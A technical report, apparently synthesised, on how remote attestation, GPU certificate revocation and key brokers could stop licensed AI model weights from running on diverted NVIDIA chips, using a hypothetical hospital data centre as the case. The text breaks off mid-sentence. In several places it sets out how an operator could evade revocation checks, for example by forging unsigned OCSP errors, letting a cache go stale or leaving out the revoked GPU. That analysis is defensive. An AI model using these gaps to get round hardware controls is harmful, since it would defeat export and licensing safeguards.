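# Attestation services and key release as checkpoints for revoked AI chips

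## What attestation, key release and chip revocation are

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted in a computer's memory while the computer works on it, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it. AI developers use it to run proprietary models on hardware they do not own. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a rival would need them to copy the model. The developer sends the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only after remote attestation, in which the receiving machine uses signed evidence to prove what hardware it has and what software it is running.

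Part of the evidence is a certificate for each GPU, the processor that does most of the computation when a model runs. The issuer can later revoke a certificate, declaring that it should no longer be trusted. If the holder of the model key checks for revocation before releasing the key, the model will not start on a GPU whose certificate has been revoked.

### A diverted GPU in a customer's data centre

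Suppose a developer licenses its model to a hospital group that wants to keep patient records on its own premises. A contractor runs the group's data centre and bought the servers through a reseller. One of the eight GPUs in one server is a diverted chip, meaning the manufacturer sold it on terms that did not allow the contractor to have it. The manufacturer discovers this from its sales records and revokes that GPU's certificate. A week later the server restarts and requests the model key.

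Much of this already happens commercially. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers inside customers' own organisations, with confidential computing protecting the model, and that models from SpaceXAI would follow. Diversion also happens. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner over servers containing export-controlled NVIDIA parts, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes companies that appeared legitimate and goods that were relabelled. Those prosecutions allege deliberate smuggling, so a hospital would not be a typical holder, but smuggled equipment could well reach a buyer who doesn't know its history. The hypothetical step is the manufacturer revoking a certificate because of a sale, when the hardware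 itself has no fault.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. The two owners want confidentiality without having to trust anyone else, and the provider wants to be able to assure them that it cannot look. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the control among them in more detail. With the manufacturer added, the hospital case looks like this:

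| Party | In the case | Controls | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The developer | Weights, software image, conditions for releasing the key | The model key |
| Data owner | The hospital group | What data goes in, what happens to outputs and logs | Its data |
| Platform operator | The contractor | Servers, firmware, network, launch of the machine | Power, network, the launch itself |
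| Manufacturer | NVIDIA | The GPU's certificate and the record of its status | To go on vouching for the GPU |

The manufacturer can revoke the GPU's certificate, but it does not hold the model key. The developer holds that key and has no control over the certificate. The contractor can shut down the hardware, which confidential computing does not prevent, but it cannot run the model without the key.

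In practice, a service called a key broker stores the key for the developer. It releases the key when the attestation result satisfies the key-release policy, the set of rules the developer has written. In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model provider is expected to run both the key broker and the service that checks the evidence, or to contract another organisation to do so.

### Signatures, certificates and a GPU's identity

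A public-key signature scheme gives its user two linked numbers: a private key *sk* to keep secret and a public key *pk* to share. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only if *s* was made with *sk* for that exact message. Nobody has a practical way to compute *sk* from *pk*.

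This leaves open whose key it is. That information comes from a certificate, a short document that names a subject and gives the subject's public key, a serial number, an expiry date and the signature of an issuer, usually called a certificate authority. Checking that signature requires the issuer's public key, which comes in another certificate from another issuer, and so on up a chain to a root certificate, which is signed with its own key. No further signature backs the root, so the checker must already hold a copy that it trusts, called its trust anchor.

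*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how attestation works in NVIDIA's H100 GPU, for which the company publishes few details. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent private key into fuses on each GPU. A Device Identity Certificate certifies the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (cryptographic hashes that serve as fingerprints of the code) to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for the attestation key with the fused key, then uses the attestation key to sign reports about its own state. A complete chain has five certificates: Attestation, Device Identity, Provisioner, Model and Root.

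To revoke a single diverted chip, the issuer revokes its Device Identity Certificate, which identifies only that GPU. Revoking the Provisioner or Model certificate above it would remove trust in every GPU whose chain includes that certificate. Revocation changes nothing inside the chip. The private key is still in its fuses, the GPU still signs reports with it, and every signature in the chain is still mathematically valid. Someone who checks only what the GPU supplies therefore cannot tell that the issuer has revoked a certificate.

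### Confidential virtual machines and GPU confidential-computing mode

The contractor controls the server's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. On an ordinary server, this would let it read anything in memory, including the decrypted weights. A confidential virtual machine prevents this. The processor creates a key for that machine alone, and the memory controller on the chip uses it to encrypt the machine's memory, so the hypervisor and the administrators can read only encrypted data. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for customers of the company's own encrypted model service, explains that programs inside run as they normally would.

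But the weights have to move from there to the GPU, which must hold them unencrypted to compute with them. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data would avoid this, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale of AI inference. Whoever controls the host can also access the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU.

GPU confidential-computing mode addresses both problems. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret session keys and use them to encrypt or sign what crosses the link. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading through the main register space of an H100 from outside, and found that 7.94 per cent of reads returned a non-zero value with the mode off, compared with 0.02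 per cent with it on. But they also found that some of the bookkeeping around commands to the GPU still crossed the link in plain text, where a hostile host could follow or partly disrupt it. NVIDIA also doesn't promise to stop physical attacks or side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like timing.

Two features of this mode matter for revocation. A GPU cannot provide it without a confidential virtual machine running on the CPU, and the operator can leave it off.

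### The roles in attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The document defines roles, and one organisation may fill any number of them. In one of its use cases, a manufacturer installs an encrypted machine-learning model on devices it sells, and the manufacturer's service sends the decryption key once a device has passed attestation. The hospital case differs mainly in having more parties.

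The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, here the server with its processor and GPUs. The verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result. The relying party, here the key broker acting for the developer, uses that result to make its own decision. Arm also describes the key broker as the relying party in Trustee, an open-source attestation system, and says the broker does not validate evidence itself.

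A verifier relies on two other roles to judge evidence. An endorser vouches that the device can produce honest evidence, typically by certifying a signing key that exists only inside the hardware. A reference-value provider supplies the known-good measurements that the verifier compares with those in the evidence. Manufacturers usually fill both roles, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. A verifier run by someone else still depends on NVIDIA. For example, Intel offers a service that can check NVIDIA GPUs with locally installed software, which gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

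The verifier follows one policy when it appraises evidence, and the relying party follows another when it uses the result. A revoked certificate can therefore block the key in two places. The verifier may reject the evidence, or it may report the revocation and leave the broker to act on it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents results that include fields for a certificate's status and the reason for its revocation, the information a broker would need to apply its own policy.

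Birkholz and colleagues warn in the RFC that a manufacturer's endorsement helps to establish what a device is but may not be enough to authorise it for anything. For example, a company that attests laptops before letting them onto its network may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer. The warning also applies to a diverted GPU, which is genuine. The people who moved it had no need to tamper with it, so its identity key is authentic and its firmware can match every reference value. It will pass any attestation that checks neither revocation status nor a list of permitted devices.

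The hospital's server also fits what the RFC calls a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on appraising all its parts. One component, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends it on together. One revoked GPU in eight can therefore block the whole server's request. If the developer's policy accepts seven GPUs, the contractor may be able to get round this by assigning only the other seven to the virtual machine and repeating the request. Even then, revocation would have kept the model off the diverted chip.

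### How the evidence and the key travel

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a deployment like the hospital's. In outline:

1. The developer builds and signs the software image, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy.
2. The contractor prepares the server, sets the GPUs to confidential-computing mode and launches the image as a confidential virtual machine.
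3. The verifier issues a nonce, a fresh random number. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs and binds it to the nonce, so that nobody can pass off a recording of an earlier answer.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and policy.
5. The key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded.
6. The broker sends the key through a secure channel into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to serve the model.

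With the diverted GPU, this process should stop at step 4. NVIDIA lists "revoked collateral" as a reason for rejection, where collateral means the certificates and supporting records the check uses. Trustee also denies requests by default from a machine that presents no valid evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the RFC's passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. The device may store the result and show it to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without reading it and receives the result directly.

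The difference between a passport and a background check matters when a certificate's status changes. If a GPU obtains its passport on Monday and loses its certificate on Tuesday, the passport is still well-formed on Wednesday, and the relying party will accept it unless that party limits how old results can be. In a background check, the relying party consults the verifier at the time of the request. Even then, the answer can be slightly out of date, because the device's state or the rules may change just after the verifier finishes. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as a gap that designers can narrow but not eliminate.

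Real systems mix the background-check and passport models. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the virtual machine sends evidence to the key broker, and the broker forwards it to an attestation service, as in the background-check model. The broker then gives the virtual machine a token recording the result, which the virtual machine uses to request the key. The token works like a passport, except that the virtual machine presents it to the same broker that gave it the token.

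### Good, revoked and unknown

The GPU's own evidence doesn't show whether a certificate has been revoked, so the verifier has to check elsewhere. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) is a standard way to do this. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number and details of its issuer to a server called a responder, which returns a signed answer. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines three possible answers.

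At a minimum, "good" means that no certificate with that serial number, and currently within its validity dates, is revoked. It does not necessarily mean that the issuer ever issued such a certificate, so the verifier has to establish that separately by checking the signatures in the chain.

A "revoked" status can be permanent or temporary. A temporary revocation has the reason code *certificateHold*, and the issuer can lift it later. A manufacturer might want to use one while it investigates where a GPU went. A responder may also answer "revoked" for a serial number that the issuer has no record of issuing, but it must then give *certificateHold* as the reason and 1 January 1970 as the date. Somebody who reads the reason without the date could mistake a certificate that never existed for a suspended one.

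"Unknown" means the responder has no status information for the certificate, usually because it does not serve that issuer. This response does not indicate a problem with the GPU, and the verifier may try another source.

A responder can also return an error, such as *tryLater* or *internalError*, or no reply may come. Errors are unsigned, so anyone who controls the network between the broker and the responder could forge one, whereas forging a "good" would take the responder's private key. In the hospital case the contractor controls that network, so the broker's policy for handling errors and missing replies is important.

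Each signed answer also gives the latest time at which the responder knew the status to be correct, and it may give a time by which newer information will be available. In the sample "good" answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, these times are 05:56:09 GMT on 11 September 2024 and the same time the next day.

### Deciding, publishing and refusing

Enforcing revocation involves three acts by different parties: deciding that a chip is revoked, publishing that decision, and refusing the chip something because of it. Deciding requires judging which GPU it is, where it has gone, and whether the terms of sale allowed that. A government or a court might press for the decision, but only the certificate's issuer can enter it in the records. The decision is then published through an OCSP responder, run or authorised by the issuer, which gives the chip's status to anyone who asks. Only a party with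 something to withhold from the chip can refuse it on the basis of that status.

In the hospital case, the manufacturer decides to revoke the GPU, its responder publishes the revocation, and the developer's key broker refuses to release the key. Each step can happen without the others. If the manufacturer decides but is slow to publish, the broker receives the status "good" and releases the key. If the manufacturer publishes but the developer's policy ignores the status field, the broker still releases the key. A developer could also keep its own list of barred GPUs and refuse one with a valid certificate. The separation also affects who is responsible for mistakes. The developer never investigated the sale, so if the manufacturer has confused two serial numbers, the hospital loses its model through the developer's refusal but must complain to the manufacturer.

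A GPU's circuits work as before after its certificate is revoked, because an OCSP responder only answers queries and sends no commands to the GPU. The verifier's software performs the check, and as Gu and colleagues describe the process, it is the user who can then choose to put the GPU into its ready state. For a revoked driver or revoked firmware, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells the user to switch to a version that is not revoked, so the change depends on the user following that instruction.

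Revoking a chip has an effect only where someone checks whether it has been revoked. The developer's broker checks, so the licensed model does not start on the diverted GPU. But the contractor could take the same server out of confidential-computing mode and use all eight GPUs to run a model whose weights anyone can download.

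## How Nvidia's verifier checks whether a GPU has been revoked

When the hospital's server requests the model key, someone has to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of its eight GPUs. NVIDIA offers a hosted service and a verifier that runs locally. The hosted service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, runs in an attested enclave in the cloud, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the local verifier discourages using it alone in production and recommends the Attestation SDK, a software kit with a simpler interface. Both the hosted service and the local verifier get each certificate's status from NVIDIA's own OCSP responder.

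### From the fused key to the status query

The check depends on a private key that should never leave the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude, from NVIDIA's patents and from intercepting what the driver does, that only SEC2, a small security processor inside the GPU, can use the identity key burned into the fuses. The contractor therefore could not copy the key, whatever driver it installed on the server.

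The GPU derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key. The Attestation Certificate for that key also contains a firmware identifier, which the verifier later compares with the one in the GPU's report. A mismatch means the key and the report do not belong to the same firmware.

The verifier next collects the five certificates in the chain. The Attestation and Device Identity Certificates come from the GPU, and the driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates. The local tool stops with an error if it doesn't find exactly five. A compromised driver could supply a false root and matching false certificates, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It then works upwards from the Device Identity Certificate, checking signatures and querying the responder about each certificate.

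The verifier's revocation queries start with the certificate one level above the Attestation Certificate. The GPU signs the Attestation Certificate itself and makes a new one when its firmware changes, so NVIDIA would gain little by tracking that certificate's status.

NVIDIA publishes a sample command for sending a query by hand, but it is unsafe to use in an automated check. Its `-noverify` option turns off verification of the responder's signature and `-no_nonce` leaves out the nonce, so a forged "good" response would be accepted. The sample's certificate also does not seem to belong to a GPU. The hash of its issuer's key matches an issuer named "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002", which suggests that the certificate is used to authenticate a file of reference values.

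The contractor might try to pass the status query by presenting the certificate of a different GPU that NVIDIA has not revoked. This fails because the public key in the Device Identity Certificate has to verify the signature on the Attestation Certificate, which the diverted GPU signed with its own fused key. The public key in the other GPU's certificate would not verify that signature.

### The signed report and the reference values

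In the local verifier that Gu and colleagues traced, the GPU's report comes only after the certificate chain has passed the signature and revocation checks, so a revoked GPU fails before the verifier looks at its firmware. The hosted service instead receives everything in one request, which, according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, contains a nonce, the GPU architecture, and a list with evidence and a certificate for each GPU. All eight GPUs have therefore signed their reports before the service examines the certificates.

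The report is a message in SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) format, an industry standard that hardware components use to authenticate themselves. On the H100 it contains 64 records, each with the hash of something the GPU has measured, such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that initialises the card. The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key in the Attestation Certificate.

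The verifier then uses the version information to fetch two files of reference values, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It must also check each RIM's certificate chain, because a forged RIM could make altered firmware look correct. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the status client in the company's newer SDK covers both GPU and RIM certificate chains. If the RIMs are valid, the verifier compares each measurement in the report with the values they allow, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

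A diverted GPU that runs ordinary, up-to-date software will pass this comparison, so it can fail only the check on the status of its Device Identity Certificate.

### How far each revocation reaches

NVIDIA can revoke certificates at several levels, and the choice determines how many machines fail attestation.

| Certificate | What it covers | What fails if NVIDIA revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Device Identity | One GPU | That GPU |
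| Provisioner | The GPUs that one provisioning authority certified | All of those GPUs |
| Model | A model line | Every GPU in the line |
| Root | All the chains that end in it | Every GPU with such a chain |
| RIM File | A driver or VBIOS release | Every GPU running that release, until its user changes version |

The names alone do not show how many GPUs share a Provisioner Certificate, but NVIDIA's switch trays, which hold the chips that connect GPUs in a rack, have a similar certificate hierarchy. NVIDIA describes the trays' provisioning certificates as tied to its manufacturing facilities. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four of these below a single certificate for one product, the VR NVL switch tray. If GPUs follow the same pattern, revoking a Provisioner Certificate could disable attestation for much of a factory's output, including GPUs that NVIDIA sold to legitimate customers.

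NVIDIA would therefore have to revoke the GPUs in a diverted shipment one by one. A smuggled consignment of a thousand GPUs would need a thousand revocations, compared with one for the hospital's server, and NVIDIA would first have to work out which certificates belong to the consignment.

Revoking a driver release is not a substitute for revoking a GPU, because it would affect everyone who runs that release. The holder of a diverted GPU could also avoid the revocation by installing a different release. When the revoked certificate is in the GPU's own certificate chain, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using "the current device or software" and get a replacement.

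Even a "revoked" answer for a Device Identity Certificate does not prove that NVIDIA targeted that GPU specifically. The OCSP standard allows a responder to answer "revoked" for every certificate from an issuer whose key is known to be compromised.

### What the verifier returns for each status

NVIDIA's verifier delivers its findings as claims, which are named fields in a signed token. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's GPU claims has a separate group of certificate fields for each of three chains: the GPU's own, the driver RIM's and the VBIOS RIM's. The group for the GPU is called `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain`, and these are the fields in it that bear on revocation:

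- `x-nvidia-cert-status` gives the verifier's conclusion about the certificate, which can be valid, expired, invalid or revoked.
- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` gives the responder's answer, which can be good, revoked or unknown.
- `x-nvidia-cert-revocation-reason` gives the reason for a revocation.
- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-response-valid` records whether the answer carried a valid signature from a trusted responder.
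- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches` records whether the answer belongs to this query or could be a replay.

A key broker that reads these fields itself should accept "good" only when the last two are true. Otherwise the answer may have come from the contractor's network instead of NVIDIA.

Software may also detect a problem through the hosted service's numbered errors, three of which concern certificate status, or through the return codes of NVIDIA's C++ SDK. The table below compares the definitions for a GPU's certificate chain.

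| Status | Version 3.0 claims | Hosted service error | C++ SDK return code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Certificate valid (unless expired or otherwise faulty); OCSP good | None | `NVAT_RC_OK`, if all else passes |
| Revoked | Certificate revoked; OCSP revoked; reason given | 5002, `CERTIFICATE_STATUS_REVOKED` | `NVAT_RC_OCSP_STATUS_NOT_GOOD` |
| Certificate hold | As for revoked, with the hold as the reason; warning claim set | 5002, since OCSP treats a hold as a revocation | `NVAT_RC_OCSP_STATUS_NOT_GOOD`, unless a setting allows holds |
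| Unknown | Certificate invalid; OCSP unknown | 5003, `CERTIFICATE_STATUS_UNKNOWN` | `NVAT_RC_OCSP_STATUS_NOT_GOOD` |
| No answer | No value defined | 5001, `ERROR_DURING_OCSP_QUERY` | `NVAT_RC_OCSP_SERVER_ERROR` or another error, depending on the fault |

These definitions come from NVIDIA's documentation, and the software may not always follow them. At least one part of the documentation is out of date. Its error list still gives Ampere and Hopper as the only supported GPU architectures, although NVIDIA's *Releases* records that the service added support for the newer Blackwell architecture in January 2025.

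The numbered errors give much less information than the claims. Error 5002 means the responder returned "revoked" for "the certificate", without specifying which one. It could be the Device Identity Certificate of a diverted GPU or the certificate for an old driver that the hospital's contractor forgot to update. The version 3.0 claims distinguish these cases because they have separate fields for the driver's certificate chain.

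Error 5001 covers both a failure to create the OCSP request and a failure to communicate with the responder, so it could result from a software bug, an outage or a blocked connection. NVIDIA also puts the "revoked" error in the same 5000 series as a general internal error and a failure to generate a token, for which the advice is to retry. A developer who treated the whole series as temporary trouble at NVIDIA's end would mistake a revocation for an outage.

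The C++ SDK's code for a status that is "not good" has a similar drawback. Judging by its name, it covers permanent revocation, suspension and "unknown" alike, so a broker that wants to treat them differently has to read the claims.

But the version 3.0 claims give only one status and one reason for the GPU's chain, even though the verifier queries the status of several certificates in it. As documented, the result does not identify which certificate NVIDIA revoked. If the developer's broker refused the hospital's server, the developer could not tell from the result whether the problem affected one GPU or the entire model line. To find out, the developer would have to query the responder separately for each certificate's serial number, or notice that every other GPU of the same model had begun to fail attestation.

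### Whether a revoked GPU produces an error or a token

The format of the result has changed across versions of NVIDIA's programming interface (API), and NVIDIA still documents the older ones. NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V1* describes a single token. From version 2, the service returns a bundle, which NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V2* describes as an overall token with the result for the whole request and a detached token for each device.

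| API version | Released | Form of the result | Claims version | How the claims cover revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | One token | 1.0 | One true-or-false claim for the GPU's chain |
| 2 | August 2024 | Overall token and one per device | 1.0 | The same |
| 3 | October 2024 | Overall token and one per device | 2.0 | The same |
| 4 | April 2025 | Overall token and one per device | 2.0 or 3.0 | With 3.0, separate fields for status and reason |

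In the older versions, the true-or-false claim `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-validated` is true only if the certificate chain is valid, belongs to NVIDIA, is within its dates, contains no revoked certificate and matches the firmware identifier in the report. If the claim is false, the broker should not trust the chain, but it cannot determine from the claim whether a certificate has expired or been revoked. This matters to the hospital because an expired certificate is a paperwork problem at NVIDIA, while a revoked one may mean replacing the GPU.

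NVIDIA's documentation is unclear about whether a revoked GPU leads to an error or to a token that records the failure. The troubleshooting guide for the Python SDK lists revocation among the hosted service's errors and says each error comes "along with an empty claim", without limiting this to any version of the API. If so, a broker would receive code 5002 and no detail. But the version 3.0 claims define "revoked" as a possible certificate status, which suggests that the service issues a token for a revoked GPU in at least some cases.

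According to the release notes, in October 2024 NVIDIA fixed a fault in which the service returned some "error tokens" for individual devices under the wrong name, for example `gpu3` instead of `gpu-3`. So the multi-GPU versions can report a failure inside the bundle. Most plausibly, version 1 returns a bare error, versions 2 and 3 return a failed overall result with an error token for the affected GPU, and version 4 can return full claims with the status "revoked" if the client has chosen claims version 3.0. NVIDIA does not confirm this, so a broker should be able to recognise a revocation in any of these forms.

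The naming fault also shows a risk in how software reads a bundle. If the broker's software had looked up `gpu-0` to `gpu-7` and refused the key only when it found a failure, it would have missed the result filed under `gpu3` and found seven passes and no failure. Requiring eight passes, or also checking the overall result, would have been safer.

In local verification, the Python SDK outputs only a list of claims, while the command-line tool that comes with it prints messages. The tool has separate messages for a revoked certificate in the GPU's chain and for a bad status in a RIM's chain. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, which documents its options, the tool produces version 2.0 claims unless the user specifies another version, so someone who installs it with the default settings gets the combined true-or-false claim, which gives no reason for a revocation. The C++ SDK supports only version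 3.0.

### Certificates on hold

A manufacturer could use *certificateHold* to suspend a GPU it suspects was diverted, but NVIDIA already uses the code to mark unfinished drivers. When it distributes a driver before general release, it puts the certificate for that driver's RIM on hold, regardless of the status of the GPU the driver runs on.

Until December 2024, the hosted service accepted such drivers. Since then, it has rejected them unless the client's request includes the header `X-NVIDIA-OCSP-ALLOW-CERT-HOLD` set to "true". NVIDIA applied the change to all of the service's attestation endpoints. The release note describes the change only for RIM certificates and does not mention a hold on a GPU's own certificate.

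The local command-line tool has an equivalent option, `--allow_hold_cert`, which lets attestation continue if a certificate "in the RIM files" is on hold. That wording does not cover the Device Identity Certificate, so it is unclear without testing whether the option would also let a suspended GPU through.

The C++ SDK's setting is more ambiguous. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* describes it only as "Whether to allow certificate hold revocations" and doesn't mention RIM files. If the setting also covers GPU certificates, a developer who turned it on to try a pre-release driver would start accepting suspended GPUs too, perhaps without realising it. It is safest to leave the setting off in production, where there is rarely a good reason to run a pre-release driver.

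The claims include a warning about certificate holds, `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`. NVIDIA describes it as a message that appears when a certificate is on hold, but lists its possible values as true and false, so software that reads it should handle either a text message or a true/false value. The warning does not identify the certificate, so a pre-release driver and a suspended GPU could both trigger it. The revocation reason in each chain's fields is a better guide to which has happened.

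Those fields do not contain the revocation date, though, so the broker cannot check for the 1970 date that marks a certificate as never issued. This should seldom matter for a GPU, because a certificate that NVIDIA never issued would normally fail the signature check first.

It is also unclear whether the overall result, `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, can be true when the verifier has tolerated a hold. NVIDIA defines it as showing whether attestation succeeded or failed, but doesn't list the claims that go into it. A developer who wants to refuse suspended GPUs should have the broker check the reason field as well as the overall result.

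### NVIDIA's grounds for revoking a certificate

The checks described so far work the same way whatever NVIDIA's reason for revoking a GPU. For a developer who wants them to stop diverted chips, it matters whether NVIDIA would revoke a certificate because a chip was diverted.

The attestation documentation explains what happens after a revocation and what the user should do about it, but contains little about what would lead NVIDIA to revoke a GPU. Its clearest examples concern software: the holds on pre-release drivers, and drivers or VBIOS versions that are "no longer usable". It recommends replacing a device with a revoked certificate chain, but doesn't explain how the device might have reached that state. Neither the troubleshooting guide nor the release notes describe a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA revoked for diversion.

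The governing document would be a certificate policy, in which an issuer normally states when it will revoke a certificate and who may request revocation. NVIDIA has a section for certificate policies on the website of its Device Identity Services, which run the certificate system for its devices. A developer planning to rely on revocation against diverted chips should ask NVIDIA which clause permits this. If the policy provides only for compromised keys and defective products, whoever had bought the GPU could challenge a revocation over the terms of a sale, and the hospital's contractor would have an obvious interest in doing so.

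The standard reason codes would fit diversion only loosely. The list that AWS reproduces in its documentation for OCSP software includes a compromised key, a compromised issuer, a change of affiliation, replacement by a newer certificate, the end of operation, a hold, the withdrawal of a privilege and "unspecified". NVIDIA might choose *privilegeWithdrawn* for a diverted GPU, reasoning that the holder has lost the right to have NVIDIA vouch for it. But the code would not show whether the cause was an export violation or something else, such as an unpaid bill. The OCSP standard also makes the reason optional, so NVIDIA could give none.

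Outsiders cannot easily tell whether NVIDIA has ever revoked a GPU for diversion. Its revocation responder answers queries about particular serial numbers but does not list everything it has revoked. An outsider would already need the right serial number, and would then see a general reason code or no reason at all. The lack of a published case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred. Firmer evidence would have to come from NVIDIA, a court or a customer who had lost access.

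NVIDIA receives information that could help it find diverted GPUs. According to the privacy notice for its hosted service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. The company could therefore notice if a GPU it had sold for use in one country kept requesting attestation from an address in another. An IP address is weak evidence of location, since a user can route traffic through another country, but a mismatch could justify a closer look at the sales records. The notice says NVIDIA collects this data to provide the service and to support security, debugging and troubleshooting. It does not mention export enforcement, and NVIDIA promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for the listed purposes.

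## Choosing who runs the verification

The developer in the hospital case could use NVIDIA's hosted service, run the check itself, or use another company's attestation service. Each option puts a different party in charge of the code that examines the evidence, but NVIDIA is the only source of GPU certificate status for all of them. For revocation, the choice mostly determines who besides NVIDIA could hide, delay or ignore a status that NVIDIA has published.

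Intel's service and Trustee each appear twice in the table because each has two modes.

| Option | Who runs the code | Source of certificate status | Source of reference values | Who could suppress or delay a revocation | If the connection to NVIDIA fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's hosted service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | No result |
| NVIDIA's local verifier | Whoever controls the virtual machine's software | NVIDIA, by live query | NVIDIA, or copies on disk | NVIDIA, or anyone who can alter the verifier | The status query fails |
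| Trust Outpost | The customer that installs it | NVIDIA, through a cache | NVIDIA, through a cache | NVIDIA or the cache's operator | The cache may go on supplying stored answers |
| Intel Trust Authority, default | Intel for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA or Intel | No token |
| Intel Trust Authority, local GPU verifier | Intel | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA or Intel | Not documented |
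| Trustee, remote mode | The developer or its agent, with NVIDIA checking the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA or Trustee's operator | No GPU result |
| Trustee, local mode | The developer or its agent | None documented | Trustee's operator | Apparently no status check to suppress | Attestation continues |
| Google Cloud | The customer, with NVIDIA's software | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, or anyone who can alter the software | The GPU check fails |

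A failed connection blocks the key only if the broker fails closed, meaning that it refuses the key whenever it cannot complete a check.

### NVIDIA's hosted service and local verifier

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the hosted service highest for security and lowest for operational complexity, but the service also depends most on the network. NVIDIA signs the result, so the contractor cannot change "revoked" to a pass before the result reaches the broker and can only block the request.

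According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier compares the measurements on the customer's own server but still depends on NVIDIA's cloud for reference values and certificate status. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's *Integration Options*, which suggests local verification for air-gapped environments, which have no internet connection, and lists "zero network dependencies after setup" among its benefits.

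According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* for the Attestation SDK, the SDK can read reference values from files on disk but sends its status queries to a server. An air-gapped site could therefore store the reference values in advance and still have no way to learn that NVIDIA had since revoked a GPU.

NVIDIA's local verifier collects the evidence and checks it, so the hospital's server would be checking its own GPUs. The developer can trust the result only if it knows nobody has altered the verifier. To confirm this, the developer could include the verifier in its signed software image and use the processor's attestation to check that this image is running. If the contractor ran the verifier on an ordinary host instead, the contractor could change the code to pass every GPU.

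The image should also set a fixed address for the status server, because the SDK can take that address from an environment variable. Someone who redirected the queries could withhold answers or try to replay an old "good" response.

### A cache on the customer's premises

Trust Outpost is NVIDIA's software for customers that want to keep verification data on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a cache of reference values and OCSP data, suited to large deployments, strict data-sovereignty rules and air-gapped systems. To use it, customers need an agreement with NVIDIA, a subscription and a service account key. The key is for authenticating to NVIDIA's services, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*.

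NVIDIA now rates Trust Outpost's network dependence as "Low", but an older version of its *Integration Options* listed it as "None". "Low" is more accurate for revocation, because a disconnected cache will not include new revocations until someone brings in fresh data.

A cache also complicates the nonce check, because a stored OCSP answer cannot contain a nonce that a verifier generated after NVIDIA signed the answer. A broker that requires a matching nonce would therefore reject genuine stored answers. If the broker doesn't require one, it has to rely on the answer's validity period to exclude old answers. A developer considering Trust Outpost should find out whether its verifier will require a matching nonce.

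Who operates the cache also matters. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording how a deployment is set up, assigns responsibility for the network path and any local cache to the platform operator and the security team. In the hospital case, the platform operator is the contractor, and the contractor could delay refreshing the cache. The developer would do better to keep the cache beside its own key broker or use no cache.

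Operators have more freedom with reference values. According to an IETF wiki page on NVIDIA's interface, the responses contain no cache-control headers, so the client's software determines how long to keep them.

### How Intel Trust Authority checks an NVIDIA GPU

Intel Trust Authority is an attestation service that Intel runs. It can check a confidential virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request, a procedure that Intel (2026) calls composite attestation. With the hospital's server, it would work like this by default:

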